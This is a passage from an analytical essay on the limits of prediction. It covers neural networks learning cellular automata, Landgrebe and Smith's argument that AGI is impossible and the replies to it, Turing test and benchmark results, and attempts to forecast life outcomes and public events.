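Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, challenge the idea that networks need this extra size. They kept the minimal design but changed the nonlinear function applied between layers. The usual choice, max(0, z), never falls as z rises. In the Game of Life, however, a third live neighbour keeps a cell alive and a fourth kills it. A quadratic function can rise and then fall. If N is the number of live neighbours and C is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, then

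2 − (2N + C − 6)²

is positive exactly when the cell will be live at the next step. For a dead cell, it equals 2 with three live neighbours and −2 with four.

Networks with adjustable quadratic functions learned the rule in all 128 runs, with as few as 29 trainable numbers. None of 16 runs with max(0, z) succeeded. A version of max(0, z) with an adjustable slope below zero also succeeded in all 128 runs when the researchers froze some of the other weights, so the quadratic form isn't essential. These results are convincing evidence that the earlier failures came from a poor inductive bias. But Ahmed and Davis tested only one step, and *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports no success with minimal networks for three or more steps.

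Transformers can learn single steps too. According to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), a 12-layer model called LifeGPT perfectly predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 new boards after training on 10,000 random boards. Its successor, AutomataGPT, reached 98.5% accuracy on single steps of rules it had not seen, after training on about a million sequences from 100 other rules. But ordinary transformers do not learn such rules reliably. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), their results varied widely between training runs, even with several million weights. Transformers with built-in convolution-like operations came close to perfect with about 10,000 weights.

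Predicting several steps at once is harder than predicting one. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) found that models predicting two to four steps ahead all did better when they generated every row in between than when they skipped those rows. This is what one would expect if the models had learned the rule but no shortcut.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

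Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They consider all programs that assign a probability P(x) to every possible dataset x within a given time limit, and choose the one that minimises

(length of the program in bits) + (average value of log₂(1/P(x))).

The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure the learner has to store. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures how random the data still look to that learner. For any polynomial-time learner, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

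Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities by training transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They chose rules from three of Wolfram's four classes, which group automata by behaviour. Class I automata settle into a uniform state, Class II repeat, Class III look random, and Class IV mix regular patterns with complicated ones.

- Rule 15 (Class II): the models quickly learned to predict the result. Each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the row has simply shifted by 48 places.
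- Rule 30 (Class III): the models made no progress.
- Rule 54 (Class IV): the models kept improving as they received more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

In a further experiment on Rule 54, one model predicted the final row directly and another could work through the intermediate rows. With little computation, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose at first as computation increased. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning to recognise gliders (small patterns that travel along the row) and predict what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned to run the short rule. A shortcut can therefore require a longer program than the process it replaces, so a learner with less computation may need to learn more.

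The definition covers every program that runs within the time limit, but the estimates cover only what gradient descent finds. Rule 90 after 31 steps would probably look random to these networks too, even though a short program predicts it. The failure on Rule 30 is therefore consistent with irreducibility but is only weak evidence for it. In another test, a transformer learned to predict eight steps of Rule 30 as well as possible, but could not fully learn to recover the starting row from the result. Finzi and colleagues also prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the number of bits. They acknowledge that this guarantees a very modest amount of structure, which is less than the experiments suggest.

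### Whether complex automata teach general skills

Learning from automata might also help a model with other tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate GPT-2 language model on each of a selection of elementary rules. The training examples were windows 100 cells wide and 60 steps long. The researchers then froze the inner layers and trained only the input and output layers on an easy and a harder pattern-completion task, and on predicting moves in strong players' chess games.

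Models trained on Class III and IV rules generally learned the pattern tasks faster than those trained on simpler rules, and Class IV rules gave the best results on chess. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity", which goes far beyond their evidence. On the pattern tasks, most models became nearly perfect with enough training, so the rules' complexity mainly affected how quickly they learned.

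Some Class III rules, including 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the harder pattern task and chess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such rules may be too random to predict, but this explanation is doubtful for Rules 105 and 150. Rule 150 sets each cell to the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, and Rule 105 gives the opposite value, so both have a doubling shortcut like Rule 90's. They look random, but anyone who knows the algebra can predict them easily. Whether the data are predictable in principle seems to matter less than what training can find in them.

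Surprisingly, models trained to predict one step ahead did better on the later tasks than models trained to predict five. Predicting one step requires only the latest row and the eight-entry table, but models trained on complex rules also attended to earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues think this more elaborate solution helped on the other tasks, although they show only that the two were correlated.

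Finzi and colleagues regard the high epiplexity of Rule 54 as consistent with these results. They also warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a later task. In their chess experiment, training on games with the final position placed before the moves gave higher epiplexity than training on the usual order. The resulting model evaluated positions better but solved chess puzzles about equally well.

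### Predictable behaviour on a larger scale

An automaton's large-scale behaviour might be predictable even if every cell is hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this by coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single cells and discards some detail. The method succeeds if the coarse-grained cells follow a simpler rule of their own, so that running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the result gives the same answer as coarse-graining the starting row and then running the new rule.

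Their main example is Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell 1 only if the cell and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001. If you divide the row into blocks of three, then replace each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0, every three steps of Rule 146 correspond to one step of Rule 128. Rule 128 makes a cell 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1.

We can check this by working backwards. Two neighbouring 1s can come only from 1111 or 1001. Three 1s in a row can come only from five. Extending 1001 by one cell can't produce them, because a 1 would have to stay 1 when its neighbours are two 0s or a 0 and a 1, which the rule doesn't allow. By the same argument, five 1s come only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start.

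Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and do not know whether a larger search would succeed. Their results show that irreducible detail can coexist with predictable large-scale behaviour, but some of the predictions give very little information. When Rule 146 starts from a random row, solid blocks of 1s become extremely rare within a few dozen steps, so the simpler rule soon predicts almost nothing but zeros. One coarse-graining of Rule 110 predicts only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial.

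The argument is more persuasive when people care about the large-scale quantity. Learned weather models forecast storms days ahead without representing individual clouds, and the pressure of a gas is predictable even though nobody can track its molecules.

### Wolfram's answer on AI and science

Wolfram accepts that large-scale regularities exist. In his essay, he argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, and that science mostly works inside them. He expects AI to help find new ones. But he answers "inevitably and firmly no" to whether AI can solve all of science, because parts of nature will always lie outside the known pockets.

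Wolfram tested this by training a 59-layer network with about 800,000 weights to predict a cellular automaton. The network trained on 32 million examples of rows 64 cells wide, and had to continue the pattern after seeing 64 steps. It usually got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only roughly right. More training helped, but Wolfram doubted that the results would improve much further.

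The broad conclusion is reasonable if some scientific questions are irreducible, but it applies equally to human scientists. As Wolfram points out, an AI system that can run programs can simulate an automaton exactly, though it has to run the whole computation. Irreducibility limits how much time a machine can save in reaching an answer, but gives no reason to think it could not reach one.

Wolfram is less convincing when he treats a network's failure as evidence. He trained another network to predict the paths of three bodies moving under gravity, and it did badly when the paths were complicated. He considers this further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible, but a small network could also fail because training missed a shortcut, as it might with Rule 90 after 31 steps.

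## Human minds and lives: the argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

A programmer who has a cellular automaton's rule and starting row can always run it forward, even without a shortcut. Nobody has a comparable rule and starting state for a human brain. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody ever will, and that machines therefore can't match human intelligence.

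They praise AI for narrow tasks such as translation and image recognition, but say it will never be possible to build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow. They think faster computers would make no difference. They don't claim that the mind is more than physical, and they accept that everything in it obeys the laws of physics.

### The premises

Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with the problems of the human world. A simplified version of their argument has four premises about AGI and complex systems, besides one that follows from the definition:

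- A1: An AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people (from the definition).
- A2: The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1: Emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that predicts it.
- B2: Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3: The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

From B1 to B3 they conclude that nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system. With A1 and A2, it follows that AGI is impossible.

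The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. B2 rules out only "adequate and synoptic" models of complex systems, so these systems may still have useful models. According to the definitions quoted in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024), a model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build or emulate the system, and adequate if it meets the requirements for a particular purpose. An adequate model may contain errors, as long as they don't matter for that purpose.

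### Seven properties of complex systems

The book lists seven properties that put complex systems beyond mathematical modelling. The table follows the summary in Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system's boundaries shift, and its elements come and go |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of element interact in different ways, and their roles can change |
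| Force overlay | All four fundamental forces of physics act together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the system's possible states don't predict the path it takes |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Small initial differences can lead to large later ones |

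The book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this makes them unpredictable almost by definition. B2 would then be true automatically, but B3 would need much stronger evidence, because B3 would include the claim that no adequate model of the brain is possible.

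If the seven properties define complexity instead, B2 is the premise that needs evidence. The atmosphere is chaotic, driven by the sun and open to its surroundings, yet forecasters predict its large-scale behaviour days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that a weather forecast is a "partial emulation" of the weather, so they also need to show that no partial emulation of a mind could be good enough for AGI.

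Simon similarly argues that equations that can't be solved exactly can still have accurate enough approximate answers. No general formula gives the exact paths of three bodies moving under gravity, but NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid and brought samples home, and has deliberately changed another asteroid's path with a collision. Simon grants that these cases are easier than the weather or the stock market because the bodies involved stay the same.

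### What non-ergodicity implies for learning

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make non-ergodicity the formal core of their argument. A process is non-ergodic when the average over a long time in one case can differ from the average over all possible cases.

They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a player's money grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the median player has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,150.

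Using the wrong average would be a serious mistake here, but the game is easy to model. Its rule fits in a sentence, and a computer can calculate the probability of every possible final amount. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The warning is fair, but it also means that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model.

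A simpler example shows that ergodicity and predictability are different properties. Suppose someone secretly picks a two-headed or a two-tailed coin, with equal probability, and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads is always 0 or 1, while the average across both possible outcomes is one half. Yet after seeing a single toss, an observer can predict all the others. Tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict them better than chance.

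The stronger part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that people and their surroundings change constantly. Like Valiant's definition of learning, the standard guarantees for machine learning don't cover a change in the distribution of the data, so they conclude that the guarantees never apply. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a system will fail. That depends on how far the distribution has moved and which patterns remain the same.

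People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. They also hold that the brain is entirely physical, which implies that at least one physical system can do this. They think a computer can't because it is a "logic system", whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations and rules. The argument therefore returns to the claim that a machine would have to emulate a brain.

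### Whether a machine must copy a brain

Premise A2 is doubtful because engineers often reproduce a natural ability by different means. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and chess programs beat people without imitating their brains. Landgrebe and Smith regard games as a special case because the rules are fixed. But they themselves define an AGI as a system that copes as well as people do, whatever happens inside it.

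Rapaport takes AI to be the study of how much of thinking a computer can carry out, which doesn't require building an artificial brain. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. Their argument has the same gap, because showing that one method fails doesn't show that every method does. But the comparison doesn't show that AI researchers have found a method that works.

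If emulating the brain were the only way to model a human mind, the prospects would be poor. *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that researchers have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm but still can't model its behaviour. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and each is itself complicated. This is good evidence that copying a brain is very hard, but much weaker evidence about systems that learn from what people write and do.

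Landgrebe and Smith could make a weaker claim, that intelligence depends on the seven properties even if a machine needn't copy a particular brain. Simon doubts that software lacks those properties. He suggests that the Game of Life may have all seven, and that neural networks show some of them during training. Their weights change, they can get stuck in different solutions, and small changes at the start can alter the result, as in Springer and Kenyon's experiments. Simon leaves open whether any of the seven properties helps a system to be intelligent.

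### Predicting one person or producing human-like behaviour

B1 is ambiguous, and Simon uses hurricanes to explain how. Meteorologists can't predict several days ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build a model that produces realistic hurricanes, with typical winds and paths. In the same way, a model might fail to predict what one woman will decide tomorrow and still make decisions as sensibly as people generally do.

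Landgrebe and Smith's argument is strongest against the claim that a machine could perfectly copy a particular person. An AGI needs only to belong to the broad class of systems with human-level intelligence. Simon compares such a system to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. It couldn't reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing, but musicians still made real music with it. A sceptic would have to show that whatever a machine leaves out is essential to intelligence rather than just characteristic of people.

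Simon also questions how well people cope with complex systems. People don't control these systems as well as an adequate and synoptic model would allow. For example, they pack both sunscreen and an umbrella because they can't predict the weather, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. People do get by with rough rules and incomplete knowledge, but nobody has shown that a computer can't do the same. Human success therefore doesn't prove that people have an ability beyond computation.

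Saba (2022), in his review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, adds that people can build systems they can't model. For example, computers can run programs that rewrite their own instructions as they run, even though no general method can predict what all such programs will do. Similarly, developers of language models specify the network and the training procedure, but they have no separate model that predicts the network's answers.

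A defender of B1 could correctly reply that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, and Landgrebe and Smith describe language models this way. But then training can produce a usable model from examples, so nobody needs to derive the equations of human thought before building the machine. Experiments are needed to find out how good that model can become.

### From "no known mathematics" to "never"

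Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what is impossible under the laws of physics, and what is impossible for mathematical reasons. They mainly use "impossible" in the mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example.

The halting problem is to write a program that can always determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no such program can exist. If one did, someone could write a second program that applies this test to itself and then does the opposite, running for ever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs for ever". The test would be wrong in both cases.

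Rapaport's main objection is that the book has no proof of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith examine the known types of model one by one and argue that each fails on complex systems. This could support the claim that nobody currently knows how to model a brain, but it doesn't show that no method is possible. They even expect mathematicians to find new types of model, though they say that modelling complex systems would take an advance that goes further than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought such an advance impossible.

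Expert pessimism is some evidence, but even combined with a survey of existing methods, it doesn't prove that no future method will work. Saba finds the book's account of present mathematics very convincing but objects that "never" is a very long time. I think this objection succeeds. The book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but well-tested physical laws rule out such machines, and no comparable law rules out AGI.

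The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument and applies it to large language models. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections, one of which is based on the universal approximation theorems. They reply, correctly, that these theorems don't show that training will find the right weights, and that the theorems cover only fixed functions, whereas people live in a changing world.

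The other objection starts from a principle, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is unproven, and that the simulation would need a description of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible path through an open environment.

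The point about measurement is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the principle offers a practical plan, but it also changes Landgrebe and Smith's claim. They now write that simulation may be possible in principle but that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. They also accept that networks have enough capacity to represent the functions. Their remaining claim is about training and data, and it could turn out to be false without any revolution in mathematics.

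### The prediction about conversation

Conversation is a good test of the book because Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. One section is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". Each remark changes the context for the next, and a conversation can go in an enormous number of directions, so they conclude that nobody could collect a representative sample of conversations to train a machine on. They expected machines to make mistakes such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or missing a pun. Rapaport notes that people sometimes make these mistakes too.

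Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-party test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge talked to the person and the machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Some models received a "persona" prompt to behave like an introverted young person familiar with internet slang. If judges could not tell the difference, they would choose the machine 50% of the time.

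| System | Persona prompt | Judges who chose the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Llama's 56% was not reliably different from chance. The test also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words into questions, to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine. Most did, although nearly a quarter picked ELIZA as the human.

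The result contradicts any version of the prediction that covers short, everyday conversation. It also shows that training data need not contain a representative sample of every possible exchange. But the test measures whether a system seems human, not whether it understands or reasons well. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given instructions to adopt a persona, although its weights stayed the same. Many judges relied on small talk, and five minutes leaves little time to check for consistency or discuss something difficult. Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably deny that passing shows mastery of language, but they would then need to say what length or kind of conversation a machine can never manage.

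In 2026 they turned to the reliability of benchmarks. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers used to compare models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a sign that the solutions had been in the training data.

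These faults make the scores hard to interpret. Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't prove their case, and that models have continued to improve on tests designed to avoid leaked answers.

Landgrebe and Smith still predict that better tests will show that machines can't handle token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. For example, Deng and colleagues' small model almost always gave the right answer to nine-digit multiplication problems that were not in its training data. If Landgrebe and Smith mean situations that differ from the training data in some deeper way, they may be right, but they need to define that difference before anyone can test the prediction.

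### Attempts to predict how children's lives turn out

Predicting what will happen to a particular person is much harder than producing a plausible reply. The best-known demonstration is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) described the challenge in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*.

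The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables covering birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, while the organisers withheld the rest and used part of them for the final scores.

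The score was

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error) / (the total squared error from always predicting the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller.

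The organisers compared the results with a simple regression that used four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's education, marital status, and race or ethnicity when the child was born, and the fourth was a measure closely related to the outcome, taken when the child was nine. The best of the 160 entries were only slightly more accurate than this regression. Different methods also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, so the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the algorithm.

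### Missing information, chance and too little data

Four years later, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They interviewed 40 families from the study and combined what they learned with a mathematical breakdown of prediction error:

average squared error = variation among people with the same recorded data + error in learning the average for such people.

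Suppose many children have identical records, and half of them end up with a grade average of 2 and half with 4. The best possible prediction for all of them is 3, which gives a squared error of 1. A learner trained on too few examples might predict 3.2, which raises the average squared error to 1.04. More examples or a better algorithm could remove the extra 0.04, but removing the rest would require new information about the children.

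Lundberg and colleagues give several reasons for the first kind of error. Some causes occur after data collection ends, such as a death in the family when the child is 12. Others occur earlier, but the survey omits them or measures them too crudely. For example, a question about whether a father sees his child may not show what their relationship is like. Better surveys could capture some of these causes. For a forecaster using data from age nine, events that nobody could have known about then are a matter of chance.

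The second kind of error probably mattered too. The teams had about six times as many variables as families to train on, which makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. With so few families, they could also have missed subtle patterns. The challenge therefore can't show how predictable these lives would be with data on millions of people.

There is little sign that lack of computing power was the problem. The data set was small by modern standards, and elaborate methods predicted barely better than a regression on four variables. This doesn't rule out a hidden rule that no efficient method could find, but causes missing from the data are a far simpler explanation, and the interviews gave direct evidence of them. The result fits Landgrebe and Smith's view that individual lives are hard to predict, but it doesn't support their conclusion about AGI, because people can't make these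 predictions reliably either.

### Population registers and language models

Countries that keep detailed records on everyone can provide much larger data sets. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish registers covering about six million people. They treated each life as a text whose "words" were events such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address, and trained a transformer called life2vec on these sequences. One task was to predict whether people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after the start of 2016.

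Life2vec did better than the other methods the researchers tried, including life tables of the kind insurers use. In a group where half the people had died, it was right about 78% of the time. But few people of that age die within four years. If 2% do, and the model is right for 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive, only about 7% of the people it predicts will die would actually do so. The predictions are useful for estimating risk across a population, but most of its predictions that a particular person will die would be wrong.

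The comparison with Fragile Families is also loose, because diagnoses bear directly on the risk of death, and no similar record exists for a teenager's future grades. Still, life2vec outperformed simpler methods, which suggests that the order and detail of events can matter when there are enough cases to learn from.

Language models can also use information that surveys usually discard. The sociologist Tobias Wolfram (2025) used such models to analyse short essays that British children had written at age 11. In *Short Essays Written During Childhood Predict Cognition and Educational Attainment Close to or Better than Expert Assessment*, he reports that the essays predicted how far the children later went in education about as well as their teachers' assessments did. The gain came partly from richer measurement, as one would expect from Lundberg and colleagues' breakdown. Verhagen, Stroebl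 and colleagues (2025) have tried to provide similarly rich data on a large scale by turning Dutch population records into more than 100 million written life histories, or "books of life", that a language model can read. Their main aim was to show that the method is feasible.

### Forecasting public events

Elections, wars and markets also depend on large numbers of people, but forecasters can follow the news about them until the day they make a prediction. Questions about the future also avoid leaked answers, because nobody knows the answer when the model responds. These questions come close to the continually renewed tests that Landgrebe and Smith ask for.

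ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models' forecasts with those of ordinary people and of "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

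In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, with scores adjusted for question difficulty. Several models were already more accurate than the median forecast of ordinary people. A forecaster who always gives one side a 91% chance, and is right 91% of the time, would score about 0.08. One who always gives 89%, and is right 89% of the time, would score about 0.10.

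The institute projected from past improvement that the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. This assumes that progress continues at a steady rate. A model that matched superforecasters would still often be unsure about events more than a few months away, as they are. A model could surpass them by noticing evidence that people miss, but it would still have to guess about events whose causes haven't happened yet.
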